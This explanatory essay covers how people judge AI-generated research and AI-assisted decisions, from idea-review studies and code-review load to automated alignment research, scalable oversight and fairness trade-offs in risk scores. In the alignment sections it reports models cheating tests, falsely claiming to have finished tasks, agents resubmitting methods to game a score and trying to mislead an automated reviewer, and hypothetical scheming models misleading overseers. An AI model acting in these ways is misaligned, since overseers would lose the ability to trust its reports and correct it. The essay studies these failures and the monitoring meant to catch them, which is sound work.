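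Two studies have measured how well experts judge research ideas. For the first, *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) collected one idea each from 49 researchers in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language. They generated others with a system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and used a language model to rewrite all the ideas in the same style. Then 79 experts reviewed the ideas without knowing their source. On a scale from 1 to 10, the AI ideas scored 5.64 for novelty and the human ideas 4.84. The comparison probably flattered the AI, since 37 of the 49 researchers came up with their idea on the spot.

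The reviewers hardly agreed with one another. Si and colleagues split them into two groups, used one group's scores to pick out the best and worst quarters of the ideas, and checked whether the other group's scores matched. They matched 56.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. By the same measure, agreement was 71.9% for papers submitted to a major AI conference, where reviewers could see results.

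The system also produced fewer distinct ideas than its output suggested. It generated 4,000 ideas on each topic, but only about 200 remained after the researchers removed near-duplicates. A later model may repeat itself less. Still, getting a distinct idea can take considerable effort even when generating another idea takes almost none.

In the second study, *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) recruited 43 experts to carry out ideas from the first. Each expert chose a topic and received an idea on it at random; 19 of the ideas came from humans and 24 from AI. The experts spent an average of 103 hours running the experiments and writing a short paper, and 58 reviewers then judged the results blind.

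| Average score (1–10) | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

Scores for the AI ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on every measure. The human ideas ended with higher scores, but if each idea is counted once, the difference is small enough to be due to chance. The study therefore shows that experts had overrated the AI ideas, but it doesn't show that the human ideas were better.

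Reviewers of the proposals had often assumed that a method would work. Once they saw the experiments, they noticed weak results, missing comparisons and high computing costs. Six AI proposals had included evaluations by people, which the experts replaced with automatic ones to save money. Leaving out those six did not change the conclusions.

Some of the drop may have occurred because the AI ideas' first scores were high partly by luck, like those of the winning programs in the earlier example of Goodhart's law. The 24 AI ideas started with an average effectiveness score of 6.0, above the average of about 5.5 for AI ideas in the first study, while the 19 human ideas started slightly below the first study's average for human ideas. New reviewers would probably have scored both groups closer to those averages even if nobody had run an experiment. All the ideas were also about prompting language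 models, so the result may not apply to chemistry or history.

In the two studies, a reviewer needed 32 minutes to judge a proposal, and carrying one out took about 200 times as long. Judging a proposal was a poor substitute for judging the completed work, because scores before and after were only weakly related in most cases. Among the AI ideas, the proposals that had most excited reviewers tended to excite them less after someone had carried them out.

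### More code for the same reviewers

Software companies have had more time to see what happens when output grows faster than the capacity to review it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies 802 developers at a company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that AI should double the number of code changes each engineer got merged. By April 2026, each active developer was submitting 2.09 times as many changes as in early 2025. Developers started using AI in different months, so the researchers could compare the change in each one's output with the change in colleagues' output over the same months. Their cautious estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46.

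The number of changes grew 3.1 times and the number of people reviewing them 1.5 times, so each reviewer's load doubled. The share of changes that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19% to about 84%. The share that received a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%.

Quality did not visibly suffer. Developers did not reverse a larger share of merged changes than before, and AI-written changes showed no sign of needing extra bug fixes in the following two weeks. Perhaps the AI reviewers caught what people used to catch, or perhaps the human comments had prevented few errors of this kind. He and his colleagues warn that these measures miss many defects, as well as code that works today but will be hard to maintain.

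Evidence from open-source projects is mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers public projects at 224 organisations that develop AI. People reviewed AI-written changes less often than other changes, with a typical gap of 8.1 percentage points. Weighting the figures by contributor removed the gap, which suggests that a few very productive accounts caused it. AI-written code may also take people longer to review. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which AI-written code went through 11.8% more rounds of review than human-written code.

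In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) examined whether the extra code led to more projects and releases, using records of more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub. They matched each developer who adopted AI tools with a similarly active one from a year earlier. Adopting all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, raised the number of saved code changes by 180%, but the number of projects a developer worked on by only 50% and the number of finished releases by 30%.

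They explain the difference by estimating how easily AI output can replace human effort. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means more of one does little to make up for a shortage of the other. If both count equally in a stage of production, doubling AI output raises that stage's total by about 21%, and unlimited AI output would raise it by only 26%.

This supports Tao's claim that the bottleneck has moved, but doesn't necessarily show that it has moved to judgment. Between writing code and releasing a product, people also decide what to build, make the parts work together and prepare the launch. Demirer and colleagues also found more new apps in app stores, but no increase in the total use of new apps during their first three months. The new apps may be poor, or people may need longer to find them, and the data don't show which.

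### More papers for the same editors

Academic journals face a similar surge. Dahl (2026), who manages ScholarOne, a system that many journals use to handle submissions, reports that these journals received 33% more papers in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. Submissions rose 81% at journals that had been getting fewer than 15 papers a quarter. The number of papers that editors rejected without sending them to reviewers, for each paper they accepted, rose from 1.69 in 2022 to 2.49 in 2025. This could mean the papers are getting worse, or that busy editors are getting stricter. Dahl says we cannot tell from the data how much of the growth in submissions comes from AI.

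*More Versus Better* (Gartenberg, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) used AI-detection software on the abstracts of 6,957 submissions to the management journal *Organization Science*. Submissions rose by 42% between 2022–23 and 2024–25, and papers with signs of AI writing accounted for nearly all of the increase. Newport's *Easy is Overrated* reports that editors rejected nearly 70% of the heavily AI-written papers without review, compared with 44% of those written without AI. They eventually accepted 3.2% of the heavily AI-written papers and 12% of papers with little AI writing. At those rates, the journal handles about 31 heavily AI-written papers for each one it accepts, compared with about 8 for papers with little AI writing.

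The editors did not know which papers the software would flag, so prejudice against AI does not explain the difference. But newcomers to the field and teams outside English-speaking countries used AI most, and they might have had lower acceptance rates anyway. The software also detects AI prose but not AI ideas, so a weak paper with a human-written abstract counts as human.

Submissions to NeurIPS, the leading AI conference, also rose 75% from 2023 to 2025, according to Gartenberg and colleagues. Interest in AI grew a great deal over those years, so the rise is weak evidence that ideas have become easier to produce.

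### Can AI do the judging?

Tao assumes that ideas will get easier to produce but stay hard to judge. AI could make both easier, and the most promising way is to reduce the work of trying an idea. Nicholson (2026), in *AI Is Ready for Primetime in Math and Theoretical Physics*, a summary of a talk that OpenAI published, reports that Tao himself uses AI to find out whether an idea fails immediately, which lets him try "crazier things". If an agent could run one of the 103-hour projects overnight, nobody would need to guess from the proposal whether the method worked. In the screening example, this lowers c, the cost of following up an accepted idea, and makes the larger pool worthwhile at a much lower V. It would help less with a drug trial or a study of how children learn, because researchers would still have to wait for the drug to take effect or the children to learn.

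Tao has also suggested keeping AI output out of human reviewers' queues. According to The Decoder's *Terence Tao says AI drives idea generation cost to near zero*, he proposes separate channels for AI-generated mathematics, such as large sets of problems whose solutions a proof assistant checks. This would reduce the load on journals, though people would still have to choose the problems.

*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports that 79% of surveyed developers used AI to understand the changes they were reviewing or to guide their review. But the survey doesn't support the idea that AI review removes the problem of volume. Interviews suggest that being overloaded leads teams to use AI, so simply comparing users with non-users would make the tools look worse than they are.

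There is less evidence on how well AI judges research ideas, and the most direct figures come from 2024 models. In their first study, Si and colleagues tested whether AI judges could tell the ideas experts had rated in the top quarter from those in the bottom quarter. The worst judge was right 43.3% of the time and the best 53.3%. The same judge that scored 53.3% was right 71.4% of the time when picking which of two conference papers, rewritten as proposals, the conference had accepted.

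These results are less bad for AI judges than they look, because the experts agreed with each other only 56.1% of the time. The second study also showed that experts' ratings of proposals poorly predicted how the projects turned out. An AI judge that matched those ratings perfectly would have overrated AI ideas as the experts did. Testing AI judges against outcomes would be better, and Si and colleagues suggest training models to predict outcomes from the results of past papers. Such a model could in principle outperform the experts, though it might lose that advantage once people began tailoring proposals to get high scores from it.

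A judge may also share the blind spots of the system that produced the ideas. In the 2024 study, Claude 3.5 Sonnet both generated the ideas and ranked them. When Si chose the best ideas by hand, only 17 of the 49 choices matched the model's, and reviewers gave the hand-picked set a higher average overall score, 5.34 against 4.85. This is consistent with the model overlooking faults in its own work, but the study did not test a different model as the judge, and one might have ranked the ideas no better. If the blind spots are shared, ten copies of the model would all miss the same faults.

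AI reviews of finished papers have a related weakness, in that they overemphasise some aspects of a paper and underemphasise others, though sources differ on which. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites research from 2025 in which AI judges' performance varied widely between tasks, and AI reviews gave too much weight to technical validity and too little to novelty. More than 30% of reviews at *Organization Science* now show some AI involvement, and the journal's *More Versus Better, Part III* describes those reviews as focusing on theory at the expense of data and methods.

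The Brighter Side of News' *AI is flooding peer review* reports that human reviews at the journal correlated with editors' decisions and that heavily AI-written ones did not, so editors seem to have noticed the difference without being told. The AI-written reviews came from busy academics using whatever tool they had, so they are weak evidence of what a carefully designed AI reviewer could do. For now, AI has added to the editors' work by giving them more papers to judge and fewer helpful reviews.

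Good questions might remain scarce even if judging answers became easy. In September, Willison (2026) quoted Tao's warning that AI is using up good open problems faster than people can replace them. Tao wrote that even a rumour that someone is working on a problem can now set off a massive AI effort to solve it first. Mathematicians may respond by keeping their most promising directions to themselves, which would leave reviewers with many answers to read but fewer worthwhile questions.

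Some ideas also cannot be confirmed by any judge until new evidence becomes available. In the third century BC, Aristarchus proposed that the Earth goes round the Sun. Patel recounts the objection that the stars should then appear to shift during the year, unless they were too far away for anyone to notice. The stars were that far away, and astronomers did not measure the shift until 1838.

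## Overseeing research done with AI

Astronomers could leave Aristarchus's idea undecided until they had better telescopes. A company deciding whether to release a new AI system can't wait that long, and it may have to rely on safety research that AI agents did and that nobody has time to repeat. Relying on other people's research is normal. A doctor prescribes a drug because of trials she has only read about. The case for trusting AI research in the same way is a short argument:

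1. AI systems can produce good research.
2. People can tell good research from bad.
3. People will therefore filter out the bad research.
4. So people can safely rely on what is left.

People's ability to tell good research from bad is a matter of degree. The reviewer in the earlier screening example rejected 90% of bad ideas, yet more than 90% of the ideas she accepted were bad. Whether that is good enough depends on what happens after a mistake gets through. For example, a programmer who merges a bad patch can reverse it the next day.

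Alignment research is a much harder case. It is the study of how to make AI systems act as people intend, and how to tell whether they will. The most informative test before release would be to give a powerful system the chance to cause a disaster and see whether it does, but researchers can't do this safely.

### The client who can't judge

John Wentworth disputes that checking is generally easier than producing, and he applied this view to alignment in *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (Wentworth, 2023). He starts with a comic video in which a client asks an expert to draw seven red lines, all perpendicular to one another, some in green ink and some in transparent ink. The expert tries to explain that nobody can do this, but the client concludes that it is possible in principle.

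Wentworth expects people who hand alignment research to AI to be in the position of a client who has little idea what to ask for or what is possible. They can't just pick a good expert, because it takes some expertise to tell a real one from a confident fraud. Training has the same problem, since people who can't recognise good alignment research can't reward a model for producing it. *Training AI to do alignment research we don’t already know how to do* summarises this objection as "garbage-in, garbage-out". Worst of all, the client doesn't notice that anything has gone wrong, so he doesn't try again.

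Managers often get good results from lawyers and engineers whose work they couldn't do themselves, so this argument may seem to prove too much. But managers usually get other evidence eventually, such as whether the company wins the case or the bridge stays up.

A reviewer replies below Wentworth's essay that understanding an idea is easier than inventing it, since otherwise someone who solved the alignment problem couldn't convince anyone else. That is a fair point, but people also find some bad arguments convincing. The reviewer accepts that delegation would need great caution, because a reckless company could ask its own AI for advice and follow reckless plans.

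If people can't judge AI's alignment research, they may not be able to judge one another's either. Wentworth advises anyone who hopes to delegate the work to learn as much of the subject as possible first, which would help with both problems, and he thinks even partial knowledge helps. His objection is therefore stronger against people who delegate research to avoid understanding it than against specialists who use AI to do more of the research they already know how to judge.

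### Carlsmith's three kinds of research

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith is more hopeful. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (Carlsmith, 2025), he aims only for AI that safely does alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. Judging research at that level should be easier than judging the work of a vastly superior intelligence, and AI could do the research much faster than people. Speed matters to him because AI may also accelerate the development of more powerful systems, leaving human safety researchers too little time.

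He points out that people can judge the process behind a piece of research as well as the research itself. A reader who can't follow a textbook on string theory can still find out whether its authors are respected physicists. Judging the work often depends on knowing something about its source. A detective may believe a detailed, consistent alibi partly because few suspects could invent one, but a superintelligence could do so easily. So AI research may be harder to trust than human research of the same quality. People usually have good evidence that a colleague is trying to get the right answer, but they may lack such evidence about a model.

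Carlsmith then sorts research by how people evaluate it. The easiest kind to evaluate aims to improve a number, such as how often a model avoids agreeing with a user's mistake. In ordinary science, people must judge whether an experiment was well designed and what its results mean, but further experiments and mathematics help correct their mistakes. In what he calls conceptual research, such as philosophy or predicting the distant future, people can only think and argue, and they often keep disagreeing. Alignment research includes all three kinds. Testing whether a model hides its reasoning is ordinary science, but deciding what many such tests imply about a more powerful model is partly conceptual.

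He plans to automate the experimental work first and use it to improve the methods for judging the rest. Suppose people can mark physics problems at difficulty levels 1 and 2 but not at level 3. They can train a model on level 1 and test it on level 2, which gives them some evidence of how it would do on level 3. This fails if the model is *scheming* (secretly pursuing its own aims), because it could do well on the problems people can mark and mislead them on the others.

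Carlsmith admits that experts disagree about which alignment research is good. He quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, complaining that people had argued for ten years over whether to believe him or the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, although both were honest. So it isn't clear whose judgment would decide whether an AI system had matched the best experts at conceptual research.

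Commercial pressure may help, because companies that want AI to find cures or plan strategy also need ways to judge its work and will pay to develop them. But a company that misjudges such work loses time and money and can usually try again, whereas it may not get a second chance after wrongly concluding that a powerful system is safe.

### Mistakes that reviewers miss

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute make this worry more precise in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026). They argue that, even assuming no AI system is scheming, people could end up confidently releasing a dangerous one.

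Science has often recovered from bad judgment. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed in the ether, a substance that was supposed to carry light, until experiments and Einstein's theory made them give it up. But in alignment research, people might discover a mistake only after releasing a dangerous system.

Bowkis and colleagues expect AI's mistakes to be harder to spot than people's. Training on human approval rewards research that looks right to human judges, so the mistakes that remain tend to be those the judges miss. AI may also make mistakes that reviewers would never think to look for. For example, an agent might name a file `scheming_test.py`, which could reveal the test's purpose to the model taking it. Agents can also produce so much research that reviewers have to hurry.

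Today's models already make many errors that are easier to catch. Their developers report that, on impossible programming tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples.

People can also go wrong when they combine papers that are each sound. Suppose ten papers report that a new model passed ten safety tests. A safe model always passes, and a dangerous one has a 50% chance of passing each test. Someone who starts with even odds that the model is dangerous, and treats the tests as independent, will put the chance of danger at about 0.1%. But suppose all ten tests rest on one assumption about how models behave. The assumption has a 10% chance of being false, and if it is false, a dangerous model passes every test. The chance of danger is then about 9%, and a hundred more tests that rest on the same assumption would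 barely reduce it.

Bowkis and colleagues offer an argument but no experiment, and part of their argument also applies to human researchers, who share assumptions too. Carlsmith also notes that even a superintelligent system may not be able to seize power immediately, so people could still study it after building it and make some corrections, if they were looking for the right problem.

### One model, two experiments

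Two studies from the summer of 2026 tested whether AI can produce good research. Both mainly used agents running Claude Opus 4.8, but their results were very different.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, took a research question from each of two unpublished papers submitted to the AI conference NeurIPS. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables is receiving data unlike the data it started with. For each question, an agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on running the model, and rented processors for its experiments. The original authors then reviewed the agent's paper as they would a conference submission.

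The agents did the engineering, including repairing failing machines and running hundreds of experiments. People had to step in only for one fault in the software that ran the agents and for practical matters such as passwords. Nine of eleven colleagues surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix.

The original authors nevertheless rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6 overall. They found the agents' opening ideas reasonable and similar to their own, but the agents had abandoned their most ambitious ideas after small, weak tests. The agent working on personas had planned to explore for 36 to 48 hours and stopped after five. The other agent ruled out six approaches within 14 hours, then argued in its paper that no method of this kind could work. Viet Nguyen, one of the original authors, called that conclusion "a huge leap". Both agents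 finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

Unlike any benchmark, the study measured whether people who had spent months on a question thought an answer was worth having. The agents also couldn't look up the original findings, because nobody had published them. But two papers can't show how often agents would fail on other questions. The reviewers knew AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team already doubted that AI would soon improve itself without limit.

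Blind review would have removed some of this bias but added noise. Kirgis and colleagues cite experiments in which two NeurIPS committees judged the same papers. The results suggested that a second committee would reject about half of the papers the first had accepted. The verdicts on the agents' papers were clear enough that modest bias probably didn't decide them. When the researchers repeated the question about tables with GPT-5.6 Sol, that agent failed in nearly all the same ways, although it found a real-world dataset.

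In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave AI agents a score to improve. They chose ten known faults of language models, including deception, agreeing with users' mistakes, and obeying disguised harmful requests. For each fault, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours on ways to retrain a small model. Each method trained the model for about 30 minutes on one processor, and separate software then tested the model on three to five benchmarks.

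A method's result on one benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that it achieved:

(new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score).

A model that goes from 60% to 80% has closed half the gap to 100%. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the shares closed on each benchmark, which for two benchmarks is the square root of their product. Closing half the gap on both gives 0.5, but closing the whole gap on one and none on the other gives 0, so an agent couldn't get a good score by fixing one benchmark and ignoring another.

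For each of the ten faults, the researchers kept one more benchmark hidden, and the agents' leading method beat the original model on it. The chosen methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. They did better in almost all comparisons using Petri, a tool that tests models in simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. The improvement did not generalise when agents worked on only one benchmark, so it mattered that people had chosen several.

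Chen and colleagues also collected ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers. On all seven faults those researchers addressed, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours. But each researcher had at most eight hours to develop an idea and no chance to revise it after seeing a score. The agents' score was the best of about 150 scored methods, so part of their lead was probably luck, as Goodhart's law would predict. Chen and colleagues accept that this isn't a direct comparison.

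The experiment can't show whether agents would fix a fault that nobody knows how to measure, or whether the retrained models would behave well in ordinary use. In an early follow-up, Claude Sonnet 5 retrained an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8 and reached a Petri score of 65%, compared with 72% for the released model. That is impressive for about 60 hours' work, but the agent was trying to raise the Petri score, so Petri was no longer an independent test.

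The two studies are compatible. Beating an untrained model is a lower standard than satisfying reviewers at a leading conference, and an agent with a numerical score can see at once whether a change has helped. The agents answering open-ended questions received only written criticism, and they mostly responded by adding caveats. AI can apparently do useful alignment research once people have built a good set of measurements, but building one takes considerable judgment. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, people recognised bad research, but they had already spent months on the same questions.

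### Claude's enzyme

On 23 September 2026 Reuters reported Anthropic's announcement that Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system. According to The New York Times' *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, a group in Copenhagen says it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. The dispute is about novelty and credit, which a laboratory test of the enzymes can't settle. To settle it, people would need to know what the group had found and when, and what it had told Claude.

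Overseers also need this information to judge whether a model can make discoveries. If a model repeats an idea that a user gave it, the result may be true and useful but is poor evidence of that ability. A search of the published literature would not reveal that the idea came from the user. Kirgis and colleagues reduced this risk by using unpublished questions and giving the agents no hints about promising approaches.

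### Judging work beyond the reviewer's skill

Few reviewers have spent months on the question that an AI system has just answered. Researchers have proposed several methods to help them, often under the name *scalable oversight*. Different methods can help reviewers check whether the work meets its specification, whether the specification captures what people meant, or whether the result is good.

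One approach is to split a large judgment into parts. Chen and colleagues couldn't read the full records of 1,601 attempts by their agents, so they used a model as a monitor to go through each record in stages and flag possible cheating. Claude Opus 4.8 then reviewed the flagged records in full and confirmed cheating in 39 attempts (2.4%). In 26 of them, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance, and in 8 it had tried to mislead the automated reviewer that approved methods. Nobody knows how many cases the monitor missed, and the agents were not trying hard to hide their cheating.

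Splitting work into parts lets reviewers apply explicit rules to far more material, which narrows the gap between what they check and what the specification requires. This approach assumes that the parts are easier to judge than the whole. Carlsmith doubts this for research papers, because checking single paragraphs may not show whether a paper is right. He also cites a 2020 experiment by the research organisation Ought, in which dividing up programming tasks was less efficient than having one person do them.

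The reviewer also has to combine the parts into an overall judgment. If a safety report depends on 200 claims and reviewers have an independent 99% chance of judging each one correctly, they have only about a 13% chance of judging them all correctly. Bowkis and colleagues add that existing methods can't combine uncertain claims well when the claims could all be wrong for the same reason.

AI critics are useful because a fault, such as a security hole, is usually easier to confirm than to find. In the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, the alignment researcher Jan Leike applies this to large programs written by AI, with a second model pointing out possible bugs for a person to confirm.

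The agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues had critics of this kind. The agents' AI reviewer never accepted a draft in fifteen rounds, and it raised many of the faults that the human experts raised later. For example, it asked whether a fixed list of words measured how wordy a text was or only its topic. This question concerns whether a measurement captures what people meant, so critics can help with the specification as well as with checking work against it.

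But the critic listed its most serious objections among many minor ones, and the agents gave them all similar weight. Both agents also relied too much on a more lenient reviewing tool that had recommended accepting early drafts. A person who uses critics must be able to tell which objections matter. Since both papers were bad, the study can't show whether the AI reviewers would have recognised a good one. This is a serious doubt because AI judges have done poorly on research ideas.

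In a debate, two models argue for opposite answers and a person decides between them. Each model has a reason to expose the other's mistakes, so the judge may only have to settle the one point that decides the dispute. Khan and colleagues tested this in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), using questions about stories that only the debaters could read. Human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% without one.

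The debaters in that experiment could quote the story, and software confirmed that the quotations were genuine. An argument about whether a future model is safe may not depend on anything so easy to check. Without an exact formula, debate also lacks the guarantees of an interactive proof. It assumes that the true side is easier to defend and that the judge can follow the decisive point. Carlsmith doubts that a large team of untrained online workers could judge new research in string theory, however many debates they heard. When the judge can follow the argument, debate could help with all three gaps, because models can also argue about whether a result is worth having.

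Replication means repeating an experiment to see whether the result is the same, which doesn't require reviewers to follow the reasoning. In 2015 the Open Science Collaboration, a large group of psychologists, published its repeats of 100 psychology experiments. Of the original experiments, 97% had reported a statistically significant effect, but only 36% of the repeats found one.

AI can make it much easier to repeat studies, and Kirgis and colleagues report that agents now reproduce published research far better than they did two years ago. Their own agents supplied code for reproducing the results in the two rejected papers. Replication brings the check closer to the specification by showing whether a claimed result is real, but it doesn't show whether the result is interesting. It also works only if the people or models repeating the work don't share the original mistake.

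Testing any of these methods requires someone who knows the right answer. Carlsmith suggests keeping recent results in string theory out of a model's training data, then asking physicists from other fields to reproduce them with the model's help. Experts who know the results can then check whether a method of oversight led the physicists to the right answer. He reports no results from such a test. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, experts similarly judged agents on questions the experts had already worked on, but the study tested the agents rather than a method for overseeing them. Experts can also compare the AI's work with research they value, so such tests can help show whether work that does what people meant is also good.

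Experts can also plant mistakes to estimate how many genuine ones reviewers miss. Suppose they hide 20 in a set of papers, and reviewers find 16 of them along with 8 genuine mistakes. If genuine mistakes are as easy to find as planted ones, the reviewers have found 80% of both, so there were about 10 genuine mistakes and about 2 remain. For AI research this estimate is probably too optimistic, because training on human approval tends to leave the mistakes that reviewers miss. Withheld results have a similar weakness. They come from questions that people have already answered, and a method that works on those may fail on a question that no one has answered.

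## Overseeing decisions made with AI

Organisations also use AI to help decide which patients get extra care and which defendants wait for trial in jail. Such a system can meet its specification and still harm people, usually ones who had no part in writing it.

### A risk score that predicted cost

Many American hospitals run programmes that give extra help to patients with complex health needs. Places are limited, so hospitals use commercial software to find the patients who need them most. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), by Obermeyer and colleagues, examined one widely used product and found that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same risk score. Among patients rated very high-risk, Black patients had 26.3% more chronic illnesses, according to Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*.

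The software predicted how much each patient's care would cost, on the assumption that sicker people cost more. But Black patients had less access to care, so the health system spent less on them than on equally sick white patients. Suppose two patients have the same four illnesses. One sees specialists regularly and costs $10,000 a year, while the other struggles to get appointments and costs $7,000. Even a perfect prediction of cost would rank the first patient ahead of the second for extra help, so more accurate predictions would not have solved the problem. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing the disparity would raise the Black share of patients getting extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

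The software did what its designers had specified. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* notes that it predicted costs equally well for Black and white patients. The failure was in validation, because hospitals wanted to find patients in need and the software was specified to find expensive ones. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that the model would have passed even a conventional validity check, since cost reliably measures how much care people use. Obermeyer and colleagues found the fault by comparing the scores with signs of uncontrolled illness, which the software did not predict.

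*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* points out that the study covered one algorithm at one academic medical centre, so the disparity may be larger or smaller elsewhere. The researchers later developed a corrected version that was much fairer and more accurate. Others have used the case to test ways of finding such faults earlier. One method, AEquity, compares outcomes that an algorithm could predict, such as total costs and active chronic conditions. It needed only 1,024 patients' records to identify the least biased outcome. People still have to think of a better outcome and collect data on it before AEquity can recommend it.

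*Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* revisits the same case and shows that the choice of risk factors also matters when a model predicts a biased proxy. Adding a risk factor can make such a model worse. For example, if police patrol some neighbourhoods more heavily than others, adding people's neighbourhoods to a model may improve its predictions of arrests but worsen its predictions of crime.

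### Benefit rules written as code

Software that calculates a state benefit has a clearer specification, because the law sets out who should receive what. *Catala* (Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko, 2021) describes a programming language for turning such laws into software. Statutes usually state a general rule and then list exceptions, and Catala programs have the same structure. For example, section 121 of the US federal tax code lets people who sell their home keep up to $250,000 of the profit tax-free, but most married couples who file together can keep $500,000. A programmer writes each limit as a separate rule and marks the second as an exception to the first. If two exceptions apply and neither has priority, the program reports a conflict, and people decide which should prevail.

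When Merigoux and colleagues translated the rules for French family benefits into the programming language Catala, they found a bug in the official implementation. They also used the proof assistant F\* to verify the core steps Catala's compiler takes to turn a program into something a computer can run. This proof doesn't cover the translation from French law into Catala, so lawyers and programmers have to judge that by reading the two together, which Catala is designed to make easier.

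AI models can write some of the code. In *Closing the Loop* (2026), Lorenzo, Pietromatera and Holzenberger used GPT-4.1 to translate French tax law into Catala, and 88.8% of the resulting code was syntactically valid. Valid syntax means only that the code follows the language's grammar, so a valid program can still pay the benefit to the wrong families.

Even a perfect translation would not show whether the law is good. Until 2015, a French family with two children received the same basic allowance whatever its income. The government then halved the allowance for well-off families and cut it to a quarter for the richest. Supporters wanted to spend limited money where families needed it most, while opponents thought the state should help with the cost of every child. Software could calculate either allowance correctly, but choosing between them is a political decision. French voters could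 at least see what their government had chosen and vote against it. Patients whom the health score ranked too low had no such opportunity, and most would not have known the score existed.

### Fairness criteria that conflict

People sometimes want a system to have several properties that it can't have at once. Suppose a court uses software to flag defendants who are likely to reoffend. In group A, 50% of defendants would reoffend, and in group B, 20% would. The court wants a flag to mean the same thing for everyone, so in both groups 80% of flagged defendants must be people who would reoffend. It also wants the software to flag 80% of the people in each group who would reoffend.

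| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Would reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Would reoffend and flagged | 400 | 160 |
| All flagged | 500 | 200 |
| Flagged but would not reoffend | 100 | 40 |
| Would not reoffend | 500 | 800 |
| False-positive rate | 20% | 5% |

The false-positive rate is the share of non-reoffenders whom the software flags. It is 100/500 in group A and 40/800 in group B, so a non-reoffender is four times as likely to be flagged in group A. This gap can arise without anyone intending it, and better programming couldn't prevent it, because the court's two requirements and the base rates fix every number in the table.

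Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives the general relationship:

false-positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × c,

where p is the group's base rate, v is the share of flags that are correct, and c is the share of future offenders that the software catches. With v and c both at 80%, the last two factors multiply to 0.2. The first factor is 1 for group A and 0.25 for group B, which gives 20% and 5%.

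The court could equalise the false-positive rates by giving up something else. If it flagged another 120 harmless people in group B, both rates would be 20%, but half of group B's 320 flags would then be wrong. It could instead flag far fewer people in group A, lowering the false-positive rate there to 5% while keeping 80% of flags correct. The software would then catch only 100 of the 500 future offenders in group A, or 20%, compared with 80% in group B.

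Chouldechova examined a dispute over COMPAS, a risk score used in American courts. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that, among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated Black defendants as high-risk nearly twice as often as white ones. Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups. In Chouldechova's data on 6,150 defendants, both claims were roughly correct. The recorded reoffending rates were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. She shows that if two groups reoffend at different rates, and a high-risk rating is equally reliable for both but sometimes wrong, a tool can't have both equal false-positive rates and equal false-negative rates across the groups.

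Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, prove a similar result for scores that express a probability. They consider three conditions:

- **Calibration:** in each group, of the people given a score of 30%, about 30% reoffend.
- **Balance for the negative class:** people who don't reoffend have the same average score in both groups.
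- **Balance for the positive class:** people who do reoffend have the same average score in both groups.

All three can hold only if the groups have equal base rates or the scores predict perfectly. Let x be the average score of people who don't reoffend and y the average score of people who do, and suppose each is the same across groups. Calibration makes a group's average score equal its base rate p, so (1 − p)x + py = p. Rearranging gives x = (1 − y) × p/(1 − p). For base rates of 50% and 20%, x must equal both 1 − y and a quarter of 1 − y. That is possible only if y is 1 and x is 0, which means perfect prediction. Kleinberg and colleagues also show that if the three conditions hold approximately, one of the two exceptions must also hold approximately.

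Software can measure whether a score meets each condition, but no measurement shows which condition the court should give up. There are good reasons to keep each. Without calibration, a score of 30% means different things in different groups, and a judge who knows this has a reason to treat people with the same score differently. Without balance, harmless people in one group get higher scores than harmless people in the other. Kleinberg and colleagues decline to recommend a choice, and Chouldechova describes fairness as "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one".

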